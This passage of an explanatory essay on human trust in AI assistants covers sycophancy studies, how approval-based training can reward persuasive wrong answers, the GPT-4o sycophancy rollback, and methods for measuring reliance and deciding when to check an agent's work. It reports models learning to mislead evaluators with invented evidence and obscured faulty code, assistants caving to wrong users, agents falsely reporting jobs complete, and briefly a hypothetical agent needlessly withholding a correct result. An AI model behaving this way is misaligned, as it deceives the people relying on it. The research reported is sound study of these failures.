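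Models may already respond to the three factors without such intervention. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found that competence, benevolence and integrity predicted how much trust models expressed in a senior manager. Models may have learned that pattern from research literature in their training text, which is one reason the study added four other scenarios.

### Artificial trust

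Researchers in robotics and human-machine teamwork have already studied this problem. *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla, 2020) proposes a model that tracks both the person's and the robot's trust in real time, so that the robot can act on it. *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, 2026) uses the term "artificial trust" for a machine's reasoning about how trustworthy a person is.

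Centeio Jorge argues in her dissertation that ability, benevolence and integrity don't fully describe trustworthiness, because what makes a person trustworthy depends on the task. If success only requires being somewhere on time, punctuality may be all that matters. A person must also be willing to do the task, and people weigh the reward against the effort and time. The engineer can look up which tank left acid service, but she may not be willing to walk to the records office at five on a Friday. If the agent asks whether she is sure, she may say yes without looking. Centeio Jorge suggests that machines ask people directly about their competence and willingness. Here, a better question would be "Have you checked the record, or is that from memory?", which is also easy to answer honestly.

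Centeio Jorge also argues, in a proposition accompanying her dissertation, that high mutual trust helps a team only when it is appropriate. She does not present this as an experimental result, but the tank example illustrates it. The engineer expects the agent to catch her slips, the agent takes her word for the facts, and nobody checks the tank number. Less reliance isn't automatically safer, though. Centeio Jorge warns that machines with the power to distrust people could harm them or undermine their autonomy. A small example would be an agent that refused to apply the correct allowance until a manager confirmed it.

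### False assumptions that go unchallenged

In the tank example, the agent has no way to know better. Assistants also fail to correct mistakes when they are able to. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, first in isolation and then inside an ordinary request for work. GPT-5.1 corrected 96 per cent of the isolated claims but only 10 per cent of those inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99 to 68 per cent, and the best performer, Qwen3.5-Plus, fell from 99 to 80 per cent.

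An engineer who asks an assistant whether stainless steel can corrode in acid will probably get the right answer. But if she asks for a notice explaining that the stainless tanks need no corrosion allowance because stainless steel cannot corrode, the assistant may write it without correcting her mistake.

These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. The tasks discouraged unrequested comments, so a model that stayed silent was partly following instructions. Each claim also had up to ten versions of the task, and it typically took between one and four tries to get a model to comply, so a single request would probably produce fewer failures. The models are also older than today's leading ones. But users do ask for "just the text", and a false safety notice is just as dangerous when they do.

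Chen and colleagues argue that the models register the error but fail to act on it. In Qwen3.5-9B, statistical measures of how unexpected the false words were to the model were nearly the same in both settings, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.96. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because some wordings are more unusual than others in any context. The model's behaviour is stronger evidence, because it corrects the same claim when nobody has asked it to do anything else.

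A user can also get every fact right but choose the wrong method. *XYBench* (2026) tests such cases, which earlier work on false assumptions largely left out because checking the facts cannot reveal them. For example, the engineer might ask the agent to find thin walls by comparing each vessel's minimum thickness with the thickness on its original drawing. The drawings and the formula are accurate, but the drawings show each vessel as built, and she can only find out how much steel is left by measuring the walls.

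Some evidence suggests, however, that a mistaken user does not always mislead the assistant. *SemVerBench* (2026) tests models on the rules that determine which versions of a software package are acceptable. On 61 hard questions, a tentative correct hint raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet model from 67 to 97 per cent, while a tentative wrong hint typically changed no more than two answers. But the models could work out these answers for themselves, which they cannot do for facts they must learn from the user, such as which tank holds acid.

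### How training on human approval works

Developers start by training a model to predict text, which gives it language and knowledge but doesn't make it a good assistant. They then train it on good answers that people have written. After that, many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works as follows:

1. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
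2. The developers train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict those choices. It can then score any number of new answers without a person reading them.
3. The assistant writes answers and the preference model scores them.
4. The training procedure adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and the cycle repeats.

Some developers replace part of the human judgement in the first step with judgements by an AI model.

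Developers want correct answers, but the people in the first step can only choose answers that look correct in the time they have. Random mistakes would add noise without favouring any style of writing, but some mistakes follow a pattern. For example, people accept wrong answers more often when the answers are confident and well organised. The preference model learns this pattern, and training then pushes the assistant towards that style.

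A small calculation shows how this can make an assistant less accurate. Let c be the share of answers that are right and f the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept. If evaluators always approve right answers, then

approval = c + (1 − c)f

Compare two styles of answering with illustrative numbers.

| Style | Right answers | Wrong answers that evaluators accept | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
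| Plain | 70% | 20% | 70% + 30% × 0.2 = 76% |
| Persuasive | 65% | 50% | 65% + 35% × 0.5 = 82.5% |

Training on approval reinforces the persuasive style, although it is right less often. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the assistant intending to deceive. Out of 1,000 answers, the plain style produces 60 that are wrong and accepted, and the persuasive style produces 175. The persuasive style gets more approval whenever evaluators accept more than about 31 per cent of its wrong answers. If they accepted no wrong answers from either style, the plain style would be approved more often, 70 per cent of the time against 65 per cent.

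### Early evidence from 2023 and 2024

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

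To find out whether human approval was a cause, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, using 23 features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 per cent.

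They also found that the preference model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a convincing answer that agreed with a user's misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the preference model still scored the false answer higher 45 per cent of the time.

The effects of optimising answers for that preference model were less clear. Choosing the best-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began. Sharma and colleagues therefore describe human preferences as one cause among several.

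Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the calculation above in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, because they measured both approval and correctness. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness.

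| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, scores from judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, scores from general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators made more errors on programs the models wrote after training, even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

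The models were small even for 2024. Wen and colleagues based the programming reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for each problem, not on human approval, after a pilot study suggested that their evaluators judged code in roughly this way. The experiment supports the idea that an assistant trained on shallow checks becomes better at passing them, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial assistants. Accuracy also did not fall as it does in the illustrative calculation.

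### The GPT-4o update and later measurements

In the best-known commercial case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

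This is a developer's account of its own product, not a controlled experiment, but OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing cause. It also points to a problem that the approval calculation leaves out. A user may sincerely prefer to hear that her plan is brilliant, without misjudging any fact, and regret acting on that answer a month later. A rating taken when she receives the answer cannot include that regret.

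OpenAI's written rules for the model already prohibited sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from those it wanted. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques and the standing instructions it gives the model, and to add more guardrails.

Newer measurements suggest that the tendency to give way comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before assistant training and present in every version after it. Assistant training includes both imitating written answers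 and training on preferences, so the result does not isolate human approval as the cause. When the user named an alternative answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

Giving way isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, challenged seven models on questions they had answered correctly and on questions they had answered wrongly. They compared the models using a measure called d′ (d-prime). If H is the share of right challenges that the model accepts and F the share of wrong challenges that it accepts, then

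d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A model that accepts 90 per cent of right challenges and 50 per cent of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.28. So does a more stubborn model that accepts 50 and 10 per cent. They differ in how readily they give way, but they distinguish right challenges from wrong ones equally well.

Two versions of GPT-6 did best, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. They gave way to wrong users in at most 25 per cent of conversations, while Llama 3.3 did so in at least 96 per cent. The other models whose d′ could be estimated reliably stayed below 0.9. A citation that the model could not check made five of the seven models more likely to give way, and more forceful wording added little. The right and wrong challenges came from different questions, which may have differed in difficulty, so the exact values are less reliable than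 the large gap between models.

The harm a compliant assistant does also depends on how often its user is right. For the model that accepts 90 per cent of right challenges and 50 per cent of wrong ones, about 88 per cent of the changes it makes are improvements if the engineer is right in 80 per cent of her challenges. With a novice who is right in 30 per cent, only about 44 per cent are improvements.

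Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive the answers. A scripted user does not react to flattery, so tests that use one can count changed answers but cannot show whether a real user would have noticed or believed the change.

### Remedies and what they need from people

One remedy is to reward answers that pass an automatic check instead of answers that people like. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness as a comparison, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This strongly supports checkable rewards where a good check exists, but people still have to decide what counts as correct. For the reading questions, three to five people without a time limit had agreed on the right choice. For the programs, people had written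 an average of 34 tests per problem. The reward that produced the misleading programs was also automatic, but it was based on only the two simplest tests. Similarly, an agent rewarded for passing the vessel program's tests would learn nothing about corrosion unless somebody had put the allowance into a test.

Another remedy is to give evaluators an AI critic that points out possible errors before they decide. This should lower f, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept, but may not lower it enough. In the calculation above, halving f for both styles gives the plain style 73 per cent approval and the persuasive style 73.75 per cent, so training would still favour the less accurate style. The critic would have to prevent about 57 per cent of the false acceptances before the plain style received more approval.

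Evaluators also have to judge the critic. If developers train it on whether people find its criticism convincing, it can learn to raise persuasive objections to correct work. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on AI help for evaluators had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, where evaluators need help most. People must be able to settle disputes between the critic and the assistant, at least on a sample of cases, and they need more than three minutes to do it. Separate experiments examine how well users catch errors in finished work.

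Developers can also try to make assistants disagree when the user is wrong. The simplest way is to instruct them. Basta and colleagues tested an instruction to change an answer only if an argument or fact survived re-examination. When users claimed authority, it cut Llama's concessions to wrong users from 97 to 11 per cent, but it also cut its acceptance of right corrections from 99 to 38 per cent. GPT-6 Luna accepted both wrong claims and right corrections less often, and became no better at telling them apart. Changing the model's internal activations may be more precise. Chen and colleagues raised Qwen3.5-9B's correction rate inside tasks from 0 to 58 per cent this way, though this gives little indication of whether the model would also reject true claims.

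Training an assistant to disagree well requires examples where the user is wrong and others where she is right, and people have to establish which is which. If evaluators reward only disagreement, the assistant will learn to be stubborn. Users also have to provide evidence beyond their own word. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had models act as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never made the change without that confirmation, including Llama, which had abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure. They also accepted at least 98 per cent of the verified requests. The engineer could similarly attach the work order for taking the tank out of acid service, which would have the number 41 on it.

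## When is it right to rely on the assistant's work?

Researchers with an answer key can work out afterwards whether a person relied on an assistant appropriately. The engineer has to decide whether to use her agent's program without one, so she needs a rule that works with what she knows at the time. Advice on single questions is an easier case to start with, because she can answer each question herself before she sees the assistant's answer.

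### Measuring reliance on advice

Suppose the engineer reviews the records of 100 vessels and decides whether each one passes. She then sees an assistant's verdicts and gives her final answers. Her first decision and the assistant's verdict are both right on 40 vessels. Only the assistant is right on another 40, and only she is right on the last 20.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways such a disagreement can end, following a scheme Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023.

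| Who was right at first | She switches to the assistant's answer | She keeps her own answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the assistant | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Only the engineer | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

The scheme leaves out the 40 vessels on which they agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether she relied on the assistant there or on her own judgement. The other 60 give two ratios:

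relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ cases where only the assistant was right

relative self-reliance = cases where she rightly held firm ÷ cases where only she was right

If she switches to the assistant's answer on 30 of the 40 vessels where only the assistant was right, her relative AI reliance is 0.75. If she keeps her own answer on 8 of the 20 where only she was right, her relative self-reliance is 0.40. A person who relied perfectly would score 1 on both.

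A simple agreement rate doesn't separate good switches from bad ones. Her final answers match the assistant's on 82 vessels: the 40 where they agreed at first, 30 good switches and 12 bad ones. A colleague with the same first answers might switch on all 40 vessels where only the assistant was right and on 2 of the 20 where only he was right. He also matches the assistant on 82 vessels, but he gets 98 right and she gets 78. The rate is also the same for both if we count only the disagreements, because each of them switched on 42 of the 60. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this rate the switch fraction and reports it alongside the two ratios.

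The same problem appears in experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But participants did not get better at overriding wrong advice. In one comparison, they overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. The overall gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

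### Work without a first answer

Both ratios depend on knowing what the person would have answered alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that in 20 of them, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice. People rarely do this when they work with agents. The engineer asked for a program because she cannot write one, so she has no program of her own to compare with the agent's, and neither ratio can be calculated.

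Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, analyse decisions in which the person sees the AI's recommendation straight away and either accepts or overrides it. They add that a first answer can distort the final one, because people tend to stick to what they have already said. Their definitions lead to a simple sum, with each term a share of all cases:

final accuracy = AI accuracy + wrong recommendations overridden − right recommendations overridden

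If the AI is right on 70 vessels out of 100, and the engineer overrides 15 of its 30 wrong verdicts and 10 of its 70 right ones, the final accuracy is 70 + 15 − 10 = 75 per cent. She accepted half of the AI's errors, well short of appropriate reliance, but she still improved the result. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure reliance and decision quality separately.

The sum works only for yes-or-no decisions, where overriding a wrong "pass" gives a right "fail". But if an engineer rejects a faulty program, she is left with no program. She can still work out a small part of the job by hand, such as five vessels, before she opens the agent's results. If one of the five holds acid, she has a good chance of noticing the missing corrosion allowance.

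### Separating bad judgement from bad luck

Scoring people by outcomes can also fault them for sensible decisions. Suppose an assistant has been right in 95 of 100 similar cases and nothing marks the next case as unusual. Following its advice is sensible, but if the advice turns out to be wrong, the decision counts as overreliance under the usual definition.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. She knows how often each party is right in each kind of case, sees the same information as the real person, and chooses between that person's own answer and the AI's. She can still be unlucky. The comparison uses four scores:

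- The baseline is the score from always following whichever party is better on average.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's expected score when she chooses case by case.
- The limited benchmark is the best expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did when the two disagreed, but in the most promising cases.
- The actual score is what the real person achieved.

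The distance from the baseline to the benchmark is the most that combining the two parties could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (benchmark − limited benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (limited benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

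The engineer's 100 vessels show how much the two can differ. The baseline is 80, the number of right answers she would have had by always following the assistant. If we assume for simplicity that the records contained enough information to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 100. She followed the assistant in 42 of the 60 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow it in 42 would have done so in all 40 cases where it was right and in 2 where it was wrong, scoring 98, while the engineer scored 78.

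Her reliance loss is (100 − 98) ÷ 20 = 0.1, and her discrimination loss is (98 − 78) ÷ 20 = 1. She followed the assistant in the wrong cases and ended up 2 answers below the baseline. But she followed it about as often as she should have, so advice to trust it less would have barely helped her.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants had answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explaining the advice did not measurably improve their performance. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much, since with explanations people did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

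The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but they lost very little by doing so. Most of their loss was discrimination loss. They also captured only a small part of the available gain. For the main results, Guo and colleagues used an estimate of the benchmark that tends to be too high, which exaggerates how much people lost, but they report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

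### When a check is worth its cost

The engineer can improve her discrimination by checking. A check takes time, though, and may find nothing even when something is wrong.

The calculation is close to the one for asking questions, but p is now the chance that the finished program has a defect, d the chance that a check finds it and c the cost of the check. L is again the loss from a mistake that goes unnoticed, and R the cost of repairing one that she finds. If she uses the program unchecked, her expected loss is pL. If she checks, she pays c whatever happens, and her expected cost is

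c + p(dR + (1 − d)L)

Checking is the cheaper course when this is less than pL, which simplifies to

p × d × (L − R) > c

The left side is what the check is worth. With illustrative figures of p = 0.05, L = 20,000 dollars and R = 500 dollars, a check that finds 40 per cent of defects is worth 0.05 × 0.4 × 19,500 = 390 dollars, so she should do it if it costs 200 dollars. A check that finds 10 per cent is worth 97.50 dollars, which is less than it costs. At a cost of 200 dollars, a check breaks even if it finds about 21 per cent of defects.

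Here are four ways she might check the vessel program, again with invented costs and detection rates.

| Check | Cost | Chance of finding a defect | Worth | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glance at the agent's summary | $20 | 2% | $19.50 | −$0.50 |
| Skim code she cannot really read | $200 | 10% | $97.50 | −$102.50 |
| Recompute a few vessels by hand | $200 | 40% | $390 | $190 |
| Have a second engineer recompute vessels from every part of the plant | $600 | 80% | $780 | $180 |

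Skimming the code feels diligent, but it costs as much as the hand calculation and loses money. At these figures, the most thorough check is worth slightly less than the hand calculation, but it would be worth clearly more if L were 40,000 dollars.

Repeating a check helps only if the second attempt can find what the first one missed. If a check with a 40 per cent chance of catching a defect finds nothing, the chance that a defect exists falls from 5 to about 3.1 per cent. A second, independent check of the same quality is then worth about 239 dollars, which is more than it costs, and a third is worth only 145 dollars. But rerunning the agent's own tests is not an independent check, and their chance of catching the missing corrosion allowance, d, stays at zero however often they are run.

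The work can still be too risky to use when a poor check does not meet the rule. In this example, the expected loss is 1,000 dollars without a check and 810 dollars with the hand calculation, including the cost of the check. Suppose a contractor would write a program with practically no risk of defects for 3,000 dollars more than the agent costs. The engineer should then use the agent and check its work. If an unnoticed defect would cost 400,000 dollars, the second engineer's check becomes the best of the four, but the expected cost is still 4,620 dollars, so hiring the contractor is better. It is therefore right to rely on the agent when the expected cost of doing so, with the best available check, is lower than the cost of the best alternative.

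The rule leaves out the time lost to false alarms, when a check flags sound work. It also requires a figure for the loss from every outcome. For a defect that could kill someone, many engineers would refuse to give a figure for L and would instead require a minimum d, however much time or money the check takes.

The hardest input to estimate is probably d, the share of defects the user catches, because people seldom know how many they miss. Experiments have measured detection rates well below what careful users might expect of themselves.

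### Learning from the assistant's record

The engineer has to learn p from experience, and a check that misses defects can lead her to underestimate it. Suppose 5 of 100 programs are defective and her check catches 2 of them. Unless the other 3 come to light later, she will believe that the defect rate is 2 per cent. At that rate her check appears to be worth 0.02 × 0.4 × 19,500 = 156 dollars, less than the 200 it costs, so she stops checking, even though the check was really worth 390 dollars. To correct this, she would have to divide the rate she observes by her detection rate (2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 per cent), which requires a realistic estimate of how many defects she misses.

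People may learn little from their experience even when it is complete. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On each of 30 trials, participants saw the AI's answer and decided whether to use it. They then learned whether it was right and reported, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

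The researchers compared these reports with a standard rule for revising beliefs:

new belief = (weight × starting belief + successes) ÷ (weight + successes + failures)

The weight is the number of past cases that the starting belief counts as. Someone who starts at 80 per cent with a weight of 10 should drop to about 73 per cent after one failure, or rise to about 82 per cent after one success.

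In 67.3 per cent of trials, participants didn't change their reported belief. Across all the trajectories that the researchers could compare with the rule, the reports moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule implied, with a slope of 0.494 where 1 would be a perfect match. Among the reports that did move, the slope was 0.949. Most of the shortfall therefore came from reports that didn't change, although the average made people look uniformly slow to learn.

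The higher slope comes from trials selected for having movement, so it does not show that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention. People who left the slider still may also have learned something. After a success in the example above, the rule gives a change of under 2 points, which a sensible person might not bother to make. Biswas and colleagues also allow for rounding and for changes too small to report.

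However, rounding is a poor explanation for participants who never moved the slider in 30 trials. Their estimates differed from the AI's actual accuracy by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task, while everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 to 21.1 points. These participants received immediate, truthful feedback on every answer, whereas the engineer may wait years to learn that a vessel was too thin.

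### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

If people could tell good advice from bad, a person and an AI system should do better together than either does alone. Researchers call this complementarity. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that makes results from different tasks comparable. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

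*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives a typical case from that review: the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, the person alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. The engineer's 100 vessels followed the same pattern. The assistant was right on 80, she was right on 60, and the pair was right on 78. In the review, pairs did worse than the better party alone mainly in decision tasks and when the AI was the stronger party. When the person was better than the AI, the pair tended to beat either alone. Pairs also showed gains in tasks that involved creating content.

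The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023 and mostly tested older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the reviewers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. That left open the possibility that newer systems had solved the problem.

Later evidence makes this unlikely. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier review for generative AI, which produces text or images. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which had been in that one. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

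The evidence for the shortfall is more limited than the total number of results implies. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, came from studies that also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Peer review also takes time, so many of the experiments must have used models weaker than today's leading ones. Stronger models would probably increase the shortfall if people kept overriding them as before, because each override would be more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

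The design of the experiments explains part of the result. In most of the decision tasks in the 2024 review, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person picked the final answer. Such a pair can beat its better member only if the person can tell which answer is more likely to be right, and Guo and colleagues found that people do this badly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that giving the AI only the parts it does best might have worked better. Their 2026 data fit this suggestion, as combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. But that comparison was exploratory, and they did not correct for the many others they ran.

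Lack of practice may matter too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 studies behind the 2024 review and finds that most gave participants little opportunity to learn. Combined results were somewhat better in studies that told people how their decisions turned out. Explanations were associated with a gain when participants also got this feedback and with a loss when they didn't. These are differences between studies, not results from an experiment that varied feedback. The motionless sliders also suggest that feedback alone will not be enough for everyone.

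These averages don't describe the vessel program very well. The engineer cannot write it, and the agent lacks the engineer's knowledge that acid will eat away 3 mm of steel. Because each depends on the other, they can easily do better together than either could alone, which is called complementarity. But this doesn't guarantee that the program is fit to use.

### Is complementarity a good standard?

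In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that researchers should stop treating complementarity as the standard for human-AI partnerships. They object that it lacks a clear theoretical basis, can be established only after the fact, concerns only relative accuracy, and ignores both the size of the gain and the effort behind it.

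Complementarity is a flawed standard for reliance because it only requires a person and an AI system to be more accurate together than either is alone. If the person is right 30 per cent of the time, the AI system 35 per cent and the two together 37 per cent, they meet the standard, but nobody should rely on them. If the AI system is always right, no partnership can beat it, so a person who sensibly accepts everything it produces will fail the test.

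The complaint about effort is just as sound. A team that raises accuracy from 95.0 to 95.1 per cent by spending an extra hour on every vessel meets the definition, though the hour could cost more than the improvement saves. Ferrario and colleagues propose aiming for "efficient complementarity", in which the user does not have to monitor constantly or deliberate at length to achieve the gain. The checking rule applies the same reasoning to a single job.

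The objection that complementarity is known only afterwards is weaker, because the same is true of every accuracy figure. The engineer judges her agent by its past work, and she can judge the partnership in the same way. Ferrario and colleagues similarly would treat past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a particular way of working is reliable for a particular task, along with proper validation, stable performance after software updates, training for users and monitoring of errors. This evidence is meant for outsiders who must decide whether to accept the joint result, such as a patient, a regulator or, in the engineer's case, the people who work beside the tanks.

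This is a better account of what an outsider should want to know, but it leaves open how much each kind of evidence should count. Ferrario and colleagues hold that the weights depend on the context, so a regulator who finds an excellent record of accuracy but hardly any monitoring can't reach a verdict from their list. Complementarity is still useful for the narrower question of whether the person or the AI adds anything to the other's accuracy.

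### Is trust the right thing to calibrate?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept calibrated trust as a goal for what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which people know the options, the possible outcomes and what they want. They argue that calibrated trust fails in large-world problems, where some of these are unknown or unknowable.

Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI system correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the system was well placed, since its answer was right, but path length was the wrong thing to ask about. Waiting, turning back or asking a more experienced hiker might all have been better than either path.

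Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels of decision: choosing among the options, choosing a strategy for making that choice, and working out what the goals and options are. Following an assistant's advice is one of several strategies, so calibrating trust only helps the user decide whether to use it. They also point out that an assistant may change what the user wants during the conversation, which changes the standard for judging its advice.

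They also apply the objection to Guo and colleagues, whose ideal decision-maker must know what each outcome is worth and which information bears on it. The checking rule has the same limitation, because it needs a value for L and a clear idea of what counts as a defect. If the engineer wants to know whether tank 14 will be safe for another ten years, she can't find out from its original wall thickness, even if the calculation is flawless, and no estimate of p for the program would show her that the wall needs to be measured.

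But large-world problems contain small-world parts. Whatever the engineer decides about the tank, she needs to know whether the thickness figures are right, and for that she needs calibrated trust. She can also calibrate her trust in the agent for more open-ended help, such as raising options she has overlooked. If it has pointed out a better method on several past jobs and a more experienced colleague agreed each time, she has some reason to expect it to do so again. This is weaker evidence of performance than a score against an answer key, but it is still evidence. Benk and Sokol say that trust is not irrelevant, and that they are criticizing its use as a general-purpose goal.

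Their alternative is to judge how people reach decisions, including whether they framed the problem well and chose a suitable strategy. They concede that this is hard to do in practice, and that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after she was injured. Until someone works out how to score a decision process, designers who follow this advice will struggle to tell whether a new tool has helped.

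A more practical objection is that attitudes poorly predict what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to questions about relying on an AI system accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed its recommendations. Raees and Papangelis likewise argue for measuring appropriate reliance through behaviour instead of inferring it from reported trust. An engineer could trust the agent exactly as much as its record warrants and still skip the hand calculation late on a Friday.

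## How well do people catch the assistant's mistakes?

The 40 per cent detection rate for the engineer's hand calculation in the examples above was only an illustration, but researchers have measured rates for two similar jobs. People who checked an agent's code in a laboratory fixed 39 per cent of its hidden defects. People who approved an agent's commands one at a time stopped 14 per cent of the dangerous ones. When people missed a defect in the code, they were usually confident that the work was right.

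### Why finished work is hard to judge

People who write a program find out along the way which parts are awkward. The engineer did not write hers, so she has to work this out from the finished program. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, and many of them felt distant from the code they had to review. One had to spend a long time understanding the code before changing something as small as a font size. Another compared reading the code to reading someone else's handwriting. When an agent fixed one fault, it might also change other parts, so developers felt they had to review everything again.

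An agent's work also looks finished. A colleague's half-done program usually has visible gaps, but an agent produces tidy code that runs, whether or not it is correct. In a survey of 203 developers, Wu and colleagues found that 51 per cent had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 41 per cent said an agent had often told them a job was complete when parts were missing or broken.

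Defects are also rare. If 5 programs in 100 are defective, an engineer who accepts everything unread is right 95 per cent of the time. She has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no defects in 20 programs, and each sound program makes checking the next one seem like a waste of time. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) checked the system's work at first but later stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

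Checking less is partly sensible when defects are rarer, because each check is less likely to find one. But the engineer may also be less careful in the checks she still does. If p is the share of programs with a defect and d the share of defects she catches, she accepts a defective program in p(1 − d) of cases. Suppose a new version of the agent cuts p from 5 to 4 per cent, and she becomes so much less careful that d falls from 40 to 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 programs, she now accepts 36 defective ones instead of 30. With d at 10 per cent, p would have to fall below about 3.3 per cent for her to accept fewer defective programs than before.

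### Automation bias and complacency

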